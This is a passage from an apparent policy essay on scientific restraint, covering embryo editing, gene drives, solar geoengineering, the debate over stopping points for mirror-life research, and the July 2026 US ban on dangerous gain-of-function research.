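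Alexis Komor, a base-editing specialist at the University of California, San Diego, told Scientific American that a "gentleman's agreement" had limited embryo editing in American academic laboratories and that the Columbia team may have broken it. If there was such an agreement, it was stricter than the 2015 summit statement, which supported embryo research. Researchers in China had also been base editing embryos since 2017, in at least one case with an American collaborator. Paul Knoepfler, a stem cell biologist, has long wanted a moratorium on heritable editing, but in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries* (2026) he opposes a ban on laboratory work like Columbia's.

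Komor's worry that the work "opens the floodgates" still deserves an answer, because this is precursor research. The team found that RNA delivery stops development and that earlier editing might prevent mosaicism, and the next laboratory can use both findings. One of the funders was Genomic Prediction, a company that tests embryos. Dieter Egli, who led the study, replied that it demonstrated toxicity that nobody could justify without a medical need. Both are right about the results, because research that finds a method's faults discourages its use now and also helps others fix it. But the suspension is supposed to last until the safety problems are solved, and nobody could solve them without embryo research.

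Laboratory work can only partly resolve the safety questions. Krishanu Saha, a biomedical engineer, told Scientific American that real safety involves the birth and long-term follow-up of a child. Animal studies can reduce the uncertainty, but the first pregnancy would still be an experiment on someone who could not consent to it. Regulators will eventually have to decide how much uncertainty to accept before allowing that pregnancy, and the word "resolved" in the 2015 statement gives them little guidance.

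The line between research and use is easier to enforce in Britain than in the United States, because one British regulator licenses the research and the law prohibits starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In the United States, Congress bars the NIH from funding embryo editing. It also bars the Food and Drug Administration from reviewing trials of heritable edits, which in practice prevents a lawful trial. Privately funded laboratories can still edit embryos for research. Universities usually send such work to ethics committees, but no law requires them to.

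### Gene drives

A gene drive is a genetic element that passes to more than the usual half of an organism's offspring. In one common design, the drive carries the instructions for CRISPR-Cas9. In an animal that inherits one copy of the drive, the enzyme cuts the matching chromosome, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into it, so nearly all the animal's offspring inherit the drive. Researchers hope to use gene drives to suppress populations of malaria mosquitoes or invasive rodents, or to make mosquitoes unable to carry malaria.

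Suppose that copying never fails, the drive does the animals no harm, and they mate at random. If a share q of the gene copies in the population carry the drive, a parent can pass on a copy without it only if both of the parent's own copies lack it, which has probability (1 − q)². The share without the drive is therefore squared in each generation. After n generations it is

(1 − q)^(2^n).

If the drive starts in 0.1% of copies of the gene, it reaches about 64% after ten generations and 98% after twelve, which is one year for mosquitoes that breed monthly. An ordinary gene with no effect on survival would stay at about 0.1%. Real drives spread more slowly, and mutations that block the cut can stop them. But a drive can spread even if it harms the animals carrying it, and researchers intend to use this to suppress pests.

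Unlike a self-spreading drive, a self-limiting drive has a necessary part that does not spread. For example, a split drive keeps the gene for the cutting enzyme elsewhere in the genome, where offspring inherit it at the normal rate. As the enzyme becomes rarer, the drive loses its advantage, so its effect stays more local and eventually fades. Self-limiting drives require larger or repeated releases, which makes them more expensive but gives people a chance to stop.

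*Gene Drives on the Horizon* (2016), from a committee of the US National Academies, proposed testing drives in stages. Researchers would move from preparation and laboratory studies to controlled field trials, then staged releases into the environment, then long-term monitoring, with a decision before each stage about whether to proceed. The committee found too little evidence to support releasing a drive, but thought the possible benefits justified laboratory work and highly controlled field trials.

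A small trial limits the damage from most genetically modified organisms, but it may not do so for a self-spreading gene drive, because a few escaped animals could carry the drive into the whole population. *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive in wild populations* (Noble et al., 2018) found in simulations that releasing a small number of animals could be enough. An open field trial may therefore amount to the full release it was meant to inform. Researchers can learn a good deal from large cages, split versions of the drive and remote islands, but cage trials provide little evidence of how an ecosystem responds when a species declines, and people or boats can carry animals off an island.

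In 2019 Target Malaria, a research consortium, released genetically modified male mosquitoes in Burkina Faso that were sterile and carried no gene drive. It hoped to build experience and local support before testing anything that could persist. The country's government suspended the project in August 2025, long before it had reached a gene drive release. Testing in stages allowed officials to stop the project while that was still easy, but it also meant that opponents could halt the programme over a step with little biological risk.

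In 2016, campaigners asked for a moratorium on gene drives under the Convention on Biological Diversity, which nearly every country except the United States has joined, but the parties only urged caution. In 2018 the parties agreed that governments should consider releasing gene drive organisms only after case-by-case risk assessment, with measures to manage the risks and, where appropriate, the consent of affected indigenous peoples and local communities. These conditions also cover experimental releases, which is sensible if organisms in a field trial can spread beyond it. Because the decision has no end date and forbids nothing outright, it is a set of conditions for each release rather than a moratorium.

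The dispute resumed in October 2025 at a congress of the International Union for Conservation of Nature, whose members include governments and conservation groups. Some scientists had asked for a moratorium on releasing genetically engineered organisms and products, including gene drives, into natural ecosystems. Members narrowly rejected the moratorium and adopted a policy of precaution and case-by-case assessment for synthetic biology. The policy does not bind governments, and the moratorium would not have either. The moratorium would have treated a sterile mosquito much like a self-spreading drive, although the mosquito's effects disappear within a generation.

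### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting a little more sunlight, most likely with particles in the stratosphere. Harvard researchers planned an outdoor test called SCoPEx. A balloon about 20 kilometres up would release at most a couple of kilograms of material, such as chalk dust, which is far too little to affect the climate, and measure how the particles behaved.

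The first flight, planned for Sweden in 2021, would have tested the equipment without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents indigenous people in the region, and Swedish environmental groups objected, and the project's advisory committee recommended waiting until the researchers had consulted the public. Harvard cancelled the experiment in 2024 without flying it.

Critics feared that the balloon test would make geoengineering seem normal, create a group of scientists and funders with a stake in it, and weaken the pressure to cut emissions. Few thought the balloon itself would hurt anyone. If the critics are right, allowing research while banning use does not solve the problem, because the research itself would have the effects they fear. In 2010, the parties to the biodiversity convention had tried to separate research from use by asking governments to prevent geoengineering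 until there was an adequate scientific basis for it. They made an exception for small studies in a "controlled setting", though people could still disagree about whether a balloon in the open sky qualified.

Supporters of the research replied that a government facing severe heat might use the technology anyway, and would then have to choose particles and doses without knowing how they behave outside a computer model. This option value argument is strong for tests that could reveal a defect, but weaker for tests that mainly show that the equipment works. The fear that research will create political pressure for use is harder to assess. Embryo editing offers a partial comparison. A decade of permitted research has led to no known births of edited babies since He Jiankui's experiment, but companies have begun promoting heritable use. That suggests research can create pressure without making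 use inevitable.

### How hard each would be to undo

Heritable editing could do serious and permanent harm to a child, but the change would spread slowly. A person with one edited copy of a gene passes it to half of their children on average. If carriers have two children each, there will be about one carrier per generation for each person originally edited. Some descendants could use embryo screening to avoid passing it on, if they knew about it and wanted to. Harm to the wider population would require many edited births, so governments could stop the practice after the first, although this would not undo any harm to that child.

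A self-spreading gene drive may be impossible to stop after the first successful release. Researchers have proposed releasing a second drive to overwrite the first, but this would leave more engineered DNA in the wild and could not by itself restore a species or food web that had changed. The most important decision therefore comes before any open trial of a self-spreading drive. Self-limiting drives leave more room to learn from field trials.

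Stratospheric particles fall out within a year or two, so their direct cooling is easy to stop. Stopping becomes dangerous if countries come to depend on that cooling. If they used particles for decades to hide a degree of warming while greenhouse gases accumulated, and then stopped suddenly, much of that warming would return within a decade or two, faster than many ecosystems and farmers could adapt. They could stop safely by reducing the dose gradually, but only if they had also dealt with the greenhouse gases. A two-kilogram test creates no such dependence, but nobody can identify the later step at which stopping would become dangerous.

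## Mirror life, 2019–2026: stopping work before it is possible

The dangerous step in mirror life research is clearly the creation of the first mirror organism that can reproduce. Nobody can do that yet, so the dispute is over how far ahead of it to stop. Stopping too early would give up useful chemistry to prevent something that may never become possible, but if research stopped too late, a careless or malicious laboratory might be able to complete the little work that remained.

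### Why a mirror bacterium might be dangerous

Many biological molecules are chiral, meaning they can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. The two forms melt at the same temperature and dissolve equally well, but they interact differently with other chiral molecules, as left and right hands fit differently into the same glove. Known life builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and its DNA and RNA from right-handed nucleotides. An achiral molecule, such as carbon dioxide, is identical to its mirror image, so life built from the opposite forms could use it too.

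*The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, by McCarty and Moorhouse, describes a 1992 experiment in which researchers in California made an HIV enzyme in both natural and mirror-image forms. The enzyme cuts short protein chains, and each version cut only chains of its own handedness. Since the mirror enzyme worked normally on mirror material, a complete mirror cell should work too. Two chemists at Purdue University replied that an escaped mirror organism would be immune to attack from ordinary life, and advised anyone considering making one to think about this first. Evolution could not produce such an organism, because it would have to reverse all the cell's molecules at once.

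Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case for danger in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, a short article in *Science* by 38 researchers, several of whom also helped write the accompanying 299-page technical report. They argue that a mirror bacterium could probably feed itself outdoors. It could not digest most natural sugar or protein, but ordinary *E. coli* grows well without any chiral nutrients, so by symmetry its mirror version would too. Achiral nutrients exist in many environments, including inside animals, and engineers could also enable the bacterium to use ordinary glucose.

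Mirror bacteria might also infect animals easily. Bacteria constantly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system normally kills them. Immune cells detect invaders with chiral receptors, then cut up the invaders' proteins and display the pieces, which helps other cells make antibodies. Mirror proteins resist the cutting and do not reliably provoke antibodies. Timothy Hand, an immunologist who signed the *Science* article, told Ornes (2026, *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*) that he had at first dismissed the danger because mammals can make antibodies against any shape, but became worried when he looked at the steps that come before antibodies. An ordinary pathogen needs special adaptations to overcome each host's defences. If those defences barely respond to mirror bacteria, the bacteria might infect a very wide range of animals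 and plants without any adaptation.

A mirror bacterium would have fewer natural enemies outdoors. Phages, the viruses that kill many bacteria, could not infect it. Many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it, and most antibiotics that competing microbes produce might not work on it. Achiral drugs could still help patients, but nobody could treat a forest or an ocean with them. Adamala and colleagues therefore expect countermeasures such as mirror phages and resistant crops to protect only a fraction of what is at risk.

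Some of these claims are more certain than others. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate who helped lead the group, said in Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025) that he was completely sure of the claim about phages. The claims about immunity are inferences from experiments on single molecules, and those about whole ecosystems are even more speculative. McCarty and Moorhouse note that "may" and "possible" appear hundreds of times in the technical report.

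### How the researchers changed course

In February 2019 the US National Science Foundation gathered about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists to suggest ambitious projects, and they recommended mirror bacteria. According to Ornes, they hoped to learn how cells work and how life began, and to use mirror microbes to make drugs that the body breaks down slowly and rarely reacts against. The foundation then awarded a team $3 million to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". Chinese and German public funders also backed mirror biology. John Glass, a synthetic biologist who attended the meeting, recalled that everybody liked the idea and that nobody there was an immunologist or infectious disease specialist.

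People outside the project raised the alarm. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, had been studying catastrophic biological risks, and in 2019 it began funding work on them by Kevin Esvelt, a pioneer of CRISPR gene drives at MIT. In February 2022 Esvelt described his worries about mirror life to David Relman, the microbiologist who had dissented over publishing the H5N1 papers. Relman consulted ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists, hoping one would find a mistake, but none did.

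In late 2023 a larger group set out to disprove the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten human existence. One member, Kate Adamala, a University of Minnesota biologist who shared the 2019 grant, became convinced that the risk was real and was embarrassed not to have seen it first. Glass said he felt ill when he realised that his two decades of work on synthetic cells might help cause a catastrophe. Before publishing in December 2024, members of the group briefed the White House, the United Nations, several governments and the main American funders.

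These reversals carry some weight, because scientists rarely argue against their own grants. But the 38 signatories developed their analysis together, so their signatures do not count as 38 independent judgements. Coefficient Giving also helps to pay for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, the non-profit that several signatories founded to continue the discussion. A separate review is therefore useful, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety examined the 2024 analysis independently and supported its main findings.

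Chance also played a part. A Minnesota researcher who had worked on mirror cells writes in *A Firebreak for Mirror Life* (Issues in Science and Technology) that she heard the early warnings only because she also happened to work on biosafety. Her team knew little about ecology or medicine, and nobody was responsible for checking the project for dangers to health or the environment.

### What the 2024 article asked for

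Adamala and colleagues recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria or other mirror organisms. They wanted institutions to forbid research with that goal and funders not to fund it. They also asked for steps to prevent the creation of two precursors, a mirror genome and a set of mirror proteins complete enough to build a cell. They suggested that governments consider monitoring sales of mirror nucleotides and passing laws against creating mirror life. They proposed no new restrictions on research on individual mirror molecules or on most work on synthetic cells of natural handedness.

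The recommendation covers organisms with built-in safeguards. Engineers could make a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient that does not occur in nature, but it might evolve to survive without that nutrient, or somebody might make a mistake. Even a perfect safeguard would protect only against accidents. Once the bacterium existed, another laboratory could remove the safeguard fairly easily, or follow the published method and leave it out.

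The prohibition would stand "unless compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers". Anyone who wants to proceed would have to show that the work is safe, a reversal of the usual burden on critics to show danger. The condition for lifting the prohibition is also stricter than earlier ones. The Berg letter allowed work to resume once biologists could contain the new molecules, and any new policy could have ended the American funding pause of 2014. Better containment would not lift the restriction on mirror life, which also has no end date.

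This resembles the strong form of the precautionary principle, but it is easier to defend here because the expected benefits are small. Chemists can already make mirror molecules without a mirror cell, and Adamala and colleagues found no use for the organism that they could not pursue in another way. Suppose a project yields a benefit B if it is safe and costs a loss L if it is not. Going ahead has a positive expected value only if the chance of disaster is below

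B / (B + L).

In the laboratory example from the first section, the benefit (B) was 100 and the loss (L) was 1,000, so the threshold was one in eleven. If the benefit were 1 and the loss a million, the threshold would be about one in a million. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at only one in ten thousand should still refuse to build the organism. The numbers are invented, but they show why scientists who disagree widely about the danger can agree not to build it.

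Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall reached the same conclusion in 2026 using a test they had designed for research on dangerous pathogens. Its criteria are whether the work addresses a significant threat to humanity, whether suitable experts have weighed the risks and benefits, and whether researchers can minimise the inherent risks. Wain-Hobson, in *More tedium to call out*, agrees that mirror organisms fail this test but thinks enhanced influenza viruses fail it too, and accuses the pair of inconsistency for defending research on them. Influenza is at least a known threat, whether or not enhanced viruses help to address it, whereas no known threat requires a mirror bacterium.

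Alta Charo, a lawyer and bioethicist, argued at a 2025 workshop that a moratorium without criteria for ending it is a veiled prohibition (proceedings in National Academies, *Mirror Image Biology*, 2026). She gave the 2015 summit's condition of "societal consensus" as an example. The 2024 condition is better because it depends on evidence. But nobody has specified how much evidence would be compelling or who would judge it, so in practice the restriction is indefinite. An indefinite restriction matters less for the mirror organism, which few people want, than it would for a useful precursor.

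### Where to stop on the way to a mirror cell

The narrowest rule would ban only the creation of a mirror organism. The J. Craig Venter Institute, where Glass works, takes a position close to this in *Risks of mirror bacteria*. It supports a halt on efforts to create mirror life and wants research on mirror molecules to continue. Such a rule is simple and does not restrict chemists, but laboratories could lawfully make every component and publish the methods. The ban would then work only if nobody anywhere assembled the components.

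In *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, a RAND physicist worries most about people who want to cause mass death. He argues that they could not do the long and expensive basic research themselves, so the way to stop them is for legitimate laboratories not to do it. That requires a wide gap between permitted research and a living mirror cell. He accepts that this might mean losing some medicines, because a failure in this field could be much worse than in others.

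The most contested precursor is a mirror ribosome. Ribosomes build a cell's proteins from genetic instructions. Without a mirror ribosome, chemists have to join mirror amino acids themselves, and Ting Zhu's laboratory at Westlake University in China needed nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids. A working mirror ribosome could greatly speed up the search for mirror drugs, but it would also supply the part that a mirror cell most obviously lacks.

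Adamala told Ornes that the ribosome was a natural place to stop because the remaining steps would be fairly straightforward. Andy Ellington, a biotechnologist at the University of Texas, doubts that mirror organisms are a serious threat, but he also suggested the ribosome as a possible red line at the National Academies workshop. He was concerned about the PURE system, a mixture of purified components that makes proteins outside a cell. If a mirror version could copy itself, researchers might put it inside a membrane and have something close to a living cell.

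*Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes* (Evans, Callender and colleagues, 2025) proposes a series of stopping points at which scientists and the public would reassess the benefits and risks before anyone went further. Its five authors all oppose making mirror bacteria, and two of them also signed the *Science* article, but they objected that the article gave too little guidance on precursors. A reader might conclude that everything short of the organism was acceptable, or might oppose any work that could ever contribute to it, which would include all of biochemistry.

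| Possible stopping point | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Building a ribosome of natural handedness from scratch | Blocks the path earliest | Gives up research on how cells make proteins, and possibly better protein drugs |
| Building a mirror ribosome | Easy to recognise; no viable mirror cell is possible without one | Gives up a more efficient way to make mirror drugs |
| Enclosing mirror machinery in a membrane or cell wall | Easy to recognise; there is no cell without an enclosure | Very close to a living cell, by which time investors may want to continue |
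| Making a mirror cell that cannot reproduce | A single cell that never multiplies is not the feared danger | Scientists have little reason to make one unless they plan to go further |
| Making a mirror cell that cannot live outside the laboratory | Limits accidental spread | Another laboratory could remove the safeguard |

Evans and colleagues think a good stopping point needs a clear boundary and a reason that people find morally significant. They say a rule allowing gene editing for "serious" disease is a bad example because people can always argue about what is serious. Their good example is the line between somatic and heritable editing, which they say held for 50 years, although He Jiankui crossed it in 2018. They suggest that building a mirror ribosome could be the prohibited step for now under these criteria.

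The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with ‘Mirror Life’* describes a workshop whose three organisers make a similar proposal for "evidence gates", scientific milestones that trigger a review. Neither scheme requires anyone to settle the whole question now, but each review might let research move closer to the organism, and published methods would remain available even if reviewers later decided to stop. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, doubt that governments can rely on adapting as the science develops, because there are few reliable warning signs. A mirror ribosome would be one, but only if its makers announced it.

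Zhu wants research on mirror molecules, including the mirror ribosome, to stay open. His laboratory has been trying to build a simplified mirror ribosome since 2016 and is still years from success. Even a working one would make only short protein chains and small proteins of perhaps 300 amino acids. A living cell needs hundreds or thousands of different components, correctly folded and arranged, and nobody has yet assembled a self-replicating cell even from natural parts. Zhu compares restrictions now to banning alternating current long before cities had electricity. He lists possible uses such as longer-lasting drugs, durable data storage in DNA, and enzymes that break down plastic.

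Zhu has an obvious stake in the answer, but he also knows better than almost anyone how hard the work is. He suggests waiting to set new rules until somebody assembles a self-replicating cell of natural handedness from biological components. He expects plenty of time to remain then because a mirror version would be much harder to make. But the time remaining depends on how many mirror parts already exist by then, and his plan would let chemists keep making more. McCarty and Moorhouse think most of the difficulty lies in creating any living cell, and that the same methods could then work for a mirror version. If they are right, Zhu's checkpoint could come very late. Restricting either the mirror ribosome or the last steps towards a synthetic cell would leave more time. Giving up the mirror ribosome would probably sacrifice less, because synthetic cells of natural handedness have many more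 uses.

George Church, a Harvard geneticist, signed the *Science* article but has little faith in moratoria. He told Harvard Magazine that "only the good guys are going to sign up for" them. He would track the materials instead. Many gene-synthesis companies already screen orders for dangerous sequences, and Church wants everything they make recorded in an encrypted database that investigators could consult if a new biological threat appeared. Tracking could catch someone who never signed a moratorium. Mirror nucleotides are also better suited to tracking than ordinary DNA, since few people buy them. That advantage will shrink if mirror drugs become common, and a well-equipped laboratory might make its own nucleotides. Tracking also needs a rule about what buyers may do, so it works best alongside a prohibition.

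Church's historical argument is weaker. He said that limits on recombinant DNA had backfired by pushing the work into start-up companies, but nearly all accounts agree that biologists observed the 1974 moratorium. In 2025 he also thought mirror life might be less than a year away, while most of his colleagues expected it to take at least a decade. More than a year later, nobody has made it. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* cites the technical report's 2024 estimate that making it within ten years would take an effort like the Human Genome Project, which cost nearly $3.8 billion. In October 2026, The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* warned that advances in synthetic biology and AI are bringing mirror life closer.

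### The evidence problem

The lifting condition requires evidence about an organism that nobody is supposed to make. In its report on synthetic cells, the National Academies committee noted that finding out whether mirror organisms can resist their natural enemies would require experiments with a complete, stable mirror system. Charlier's model has the same difficulty. High containment does not solve it, because experimenters would have to learn how to build the organism before they could test it, and they could not unlearn it. Infecting a few laboratory animals would also reveal little about how the organism would behave in soil or the sea.

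Indirect evidence could still change the assessment. The worst outcome requires a mirror bacterium to find food outside the laboratory, escape its enemies, and multiply inside its hosts despite their immune systems. Evidence that one of these steps reliably fails could make the danger seem much smaller, and researchers could gather it without building the organism. Participants in the 2025 workshop raised several of the questions in the table, and the possible tests follow from those questions.

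| Question | Indirect test | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Would immune systems respond? | Expose animals or laboratory-grown tissue to mirror proteins and sugars, once and repeatedly | How they would respond to a whole cell that is multiplying |
| Could it find enough food? | Grow ordinary bacteria on only the achiral nutrients found in soil, seawater or blood | Whether an engineered strain could use ordinary sugar |
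| Would microbes eat it? | Offer them harmless particles coated with mirror molecules | Whether they could live on mirror prey, and how both would evolve |
| Do mirror organisms already exist? | Search the environment for mirror versions of molecules that life normally makes in one form | Very little if the search succeeds; nearly everything if it fails |

The immune tests probably matter most. Some critics of the warning point out that glycans, the sugar chains on the surface of cells, already occur in both left- and right-handed forms, even on pathogens. They add that immune systems recognise both forms, so a mirror bacterium might provoke a stronger reaction than mirror proteins do on their own. Chemists can test this with isolated molecules. A consistently strong reaction across many kinds of animal would seriously weaken the case for danger, although plants and insects have different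 defences and would need separate tests.

An ordinary bacterium grown on achiral nutrients should grow just as its mirror twin would, so the result of the food test applies directly to the twin. But if the bacterium starved, this would be reassuring only about that strain. Esvelt told Ornes that the main uncertainty is which bacterium, with which genes and diet, would do the most harm, not whether mirror life is dangerous. Indirect tests are more likely to confirm the danger than to rule it out, because one sufficiently dangerous design would confirm the warning, while evidence of safety would have to hold for any strain that somebody might design.

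Studies of mirror life can also help people who would misuse them. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, warns that filling every gap in knowledge could speed up the threat, and has published a framework for choosing studies that would not. Measuring how the immune system reacts to a mirror protein gives little help to someone building a mirror cell, but working out which species would spread best outdoors could help a good deal. Adamala and colleagues similarly wanted preparatory research to be open and international but to avoid producing the key precursors.

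Without such studies, the suspension would have no option value in the sense used in the first section. The only argument for it would be that the benefits are too small to justify the risk. That argument is strong for a mirror organism but much weaker for a mirror ribosome, where a few years of immune research might change the decision.

### Calls and rules

Most of the institutional response has been advice. At the 2025 anniversary meeting at Asilomar, researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement opposing the creation of mirror life until research has convincingly ruled out severe risks. Some signatories conceded in Think Global Health that self-restraint was not enough and asked for lasting policy. The statement's condition for allowing mirror life to be created is close to the one in *Science* and has the same problem with evidence.

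UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee has called for a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. Charo pointed out that it has no means of enforcement. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board issued a brief on the subject. Its summary, *Mirror Life*, describes the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as extraordinarily high. The board proposed a global forum to define red lines. A forum could be useful because scientists still disagree about the ribosome, but the proposal leaves that disagreement to be settled later.

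The National Academies held their workshop in September 2025 at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund. The proceedings, published in 2026, record individual opinions and make no recommendations. Several participants wanted unambiguous stopping points and a research agenda, while one thought it premature to choose measures for reducing the risk. Charo also warned about careless definitions. Some bans on human cloning in the 1990s covered laboratory work as well as reproduction, and some restrictions on fetal tissue in the 1970s covered embryos, because legislators had defined a fetus as anything that develops from a fertilised egg. A ban on "mirror biology" could similarly hinder drug research.

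The National Academies' report on synthetic cells expresses less concern about the danger. One of its hypothetical cases is a mirror version of *Prochlorococcus marinus*, a tiny photosynthetic bacterium common in the ocean, which people might release to absorb carbon dioxide. The committee called the concerns about mirror cells hypothetical and expected shortages of usable nutrients to limit their growth. It thought the risk would depend mainly on the functions engineers gave an organism, and noted that this one does best in the sea and needs sunlight, so it might be unlikely to infect people.

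The example is less reassuring than the committee suggests. A photosynthetic organism can make its own food from achiral materials, so a shortage of chiral nutrients would restrain it less than it would restrain most bacteria. The committee noted that *P. marinus* may also need some organic nutrients from its surroundings. But if an engineer removed that need, the organism could consume nutrients that ordinary plankton need while few predators ate it. It would also have been released into the open ocean deliberately. *Wired* had singled out a photosynthetic mirror microbe as a threat to all life as early as 2010.

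Kalra and colleagues published the most detailed plan in July 2026. They argue that governments have to act before the first mirror organism exists, because containment may become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. They want the United States to work openly with China and other scientific powers, avoid statements that could start a competition, and promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects another country of doing so. The usual fear of falling behind in weapons makes less sense here, because a mirror bacterium would threaten the country that made it as much as any other, and a second programme would only add another possible source of an accident.

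Binding measures are much rarer. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other philanthropic funders have said they will not fund research leading to a mirror microbe, but this binds only people who seek their funding. A footnote in the US government's July 2026 policy prohibits creating mirror organisms, according to Wain-Hobson's *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*. No treaty prohibits creating them, and RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* notes that there is no established way to decide which precursor work to restrict and which only to monitor.

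### Why the pause has held

Nobody has openly resumed the effort to build a mirror cell since December 2024. Rahul Matthan, a lawyer writing in Mint in May 2026, gives five reasons for this: the field agreed that nobody could contain the harm, no commercial money had gone into the dangerous capability, the community was small, no state had made its standing depend on being first, and the pioneers were willing to stop. He thinks all five conditions were necessary and that AI development meets none of them. The earlier episodes provide a rough test of his argument.

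| Condition | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | H5N1, 2012–13 | Heritable editing, 2015–18 | Mirror life since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the harm | No | No | Broad agreement that clinical use was premature | Partial |
| No commercial money | Mostly, apart from a patent application | Yes | Mostly | Yes for cells, no for molecules |
| Small field | Yes | Yes | No | Yes for cells, less so for molecules |
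| No state rivalry | Yes | Yes | Yes | So far |
| Pioneers willing to stop | Yes | Yes, for a year | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Held until new rules arrived | Researchers ended it | One researcher defected | No known breach |

Suspending research does not seem to require agreement on the harm. In 1974 biologists disagreed about the danger of recombinant DNA and still held back, partly because they expected a meeting within months. The agreement on mirror life is also less complete than Matthan suggests. Ellington told Ornes that mirror life was about "position 382" on his list of threats to humanity. Nearly everyone accepts the narrower conclusion that nobody should build the organism at present, which people can reach because they fear a catastrophe or because they see no reason to take even a small risk.

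The size of the field matters more. In heritable editing, most of the leading scientists were willing to wait, but so many laboratories had the necessary skills that one determined researcher could go ahead anyway. Building a mirror cell requires several kinds of rare expertise and a lot of money, so a handful of people and funders can stop it. Adamala and Glass could have a large effect by giving up the project because so few others could have taken it over.

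The effect of money and rivalry is harder to judge. The H5N1 researchers ended their halt despite having little commercial backing, so the absence of money does not guarantee that a pause will last. State rivalry was not a serious factor in any of the earlier episodes in the table, so they cannot show whether a voluntary pause would survive it. Kalra and colleagues worry that a government might come to see mirror life as a weapon it could control. China, Germany and the United States have all funded mirror biology, though as ordinary science and without openly racing each other.

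Matthan's list also leaves out the two simplest explanations. The researchers gave up a distant goal but kept most of their other work, so the pause disrupted them far less than halting their daily experiments would have. More importantly, nobody could have built a mirror organism in the past two years, so the lack of a mirror bacterium is no evidence that the restraint works. The 2024 appeal did, however, change what some scientists and funders chose to pursue.

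A working mirror ribosome would make restraint harder. Drug companies would have a reason to invest, more laboratories would acquire the skills, and a government might start to worry about a rival's lead. Several conditions that have made restraint easy could therefore disappear at about the same time, just as a mirror cell came closer to being possible.

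## The US ban on dangerous gain-of-function research and its exemption for computation

The American prohibition on creating mirror organisms is a footnote to a policy mainly about pathogens. The policy, dated 20 July 2026, comes from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which coordinates science policy across federal agencies. It bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research" but barely restricts in silico research (research done entirely by computation). A biologist may therefore use a federal grant to design a prohibited organism, but not to make it.

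### The 2025 order and the suspended grants

After the funding pause of 2014–17, separate federal rules covered enhanced pathogens and dual-use research in general, until OSTP combined them in May 2024. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), an extract from *Science*, reports that the combined policy covers more experiments than the old rules did, but fewer than officials had proposed in 2023. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had estimated how many deaths such laboratories could be expected to cause, gave the new policy an A minus. He told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was clearer and more specific than the old guidance, but he was disappointed at how little the public would learn about the projects.

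The 2024 policy never took effect. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that universities had prepared for it to start on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), which gave OSTP 120 days to revise or replace the policy. In the meantime agencies had to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States. They also had to end funding for such research in China, in other "countries of concern", and in any country without adequate oversight.

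The suspension would last at least until the new policy was complete. Unlike the 2014 pause, it came with no plan to study the hazard, so it had little option value.

The NIH stopped accepting applications for such research within two days, in its *Implementation Update* (2025) of 7 May. Its second *Implementation Update* (2025), on 18 June, announced that the agency would suspend existing projects, ruled out exceptions, and gave grant holders until 30 June to search their own work for anything the agency had missed.

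By late July the NIH had suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 on tuberculosis. The NIH had flagged 12 of these because they might make the bacterium resistant to treatment. According to the group, most of the studies used common methods to find genes that already help the bacterium survive drugs or immune attack, and some aimed to weaken it. The group has an interest in the grants, but others made the same complaint. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) wrote on behalf of 40 organisations that the NIH had halted experiments that tuberculosis researchers had performed safely for more than 40 years.

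People who wanted tighter rules were also dissatisfied. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and longstanding critic of gain-of-function research, said that dozens of projects on SARS, MERS and bird flu met the order's definition (Britschgi, 2025, *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*). Almost none were on the list, and he blamed the officials who managed virology grants for not reporting them.

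OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reprints a post in which the NIH gave its own explanation. Staff at its infectious disease institute had identified projects that might meet the definition, then removed those they judged harmless. The NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, ordered them to submit the full list. This explains why tuberculosis studies were included, but not why any virus projects were missing. If Ebright is right, the suspension stopped a lot of low-risk research and missed much of the work that had prompted it.

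OSTP missed its 120-day deadline of 2 September 2025 by more than ten months. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist who reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor until August 2025, told Britschgi that there was no practical reason for the delay. He said the arguments he saw were about how much to disclose to the public and whether officials could bypass the process on national security grounds.

### What the July 2026 policy prohibits

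OSTP's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) defines dangerous gain-of-function research by a test with two parts, and a project has to meet both. First, the work must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful
- weakening a useful immune response to it, or a vaccine against it
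- making it resist useful drugs or other treatments, or evade detection
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
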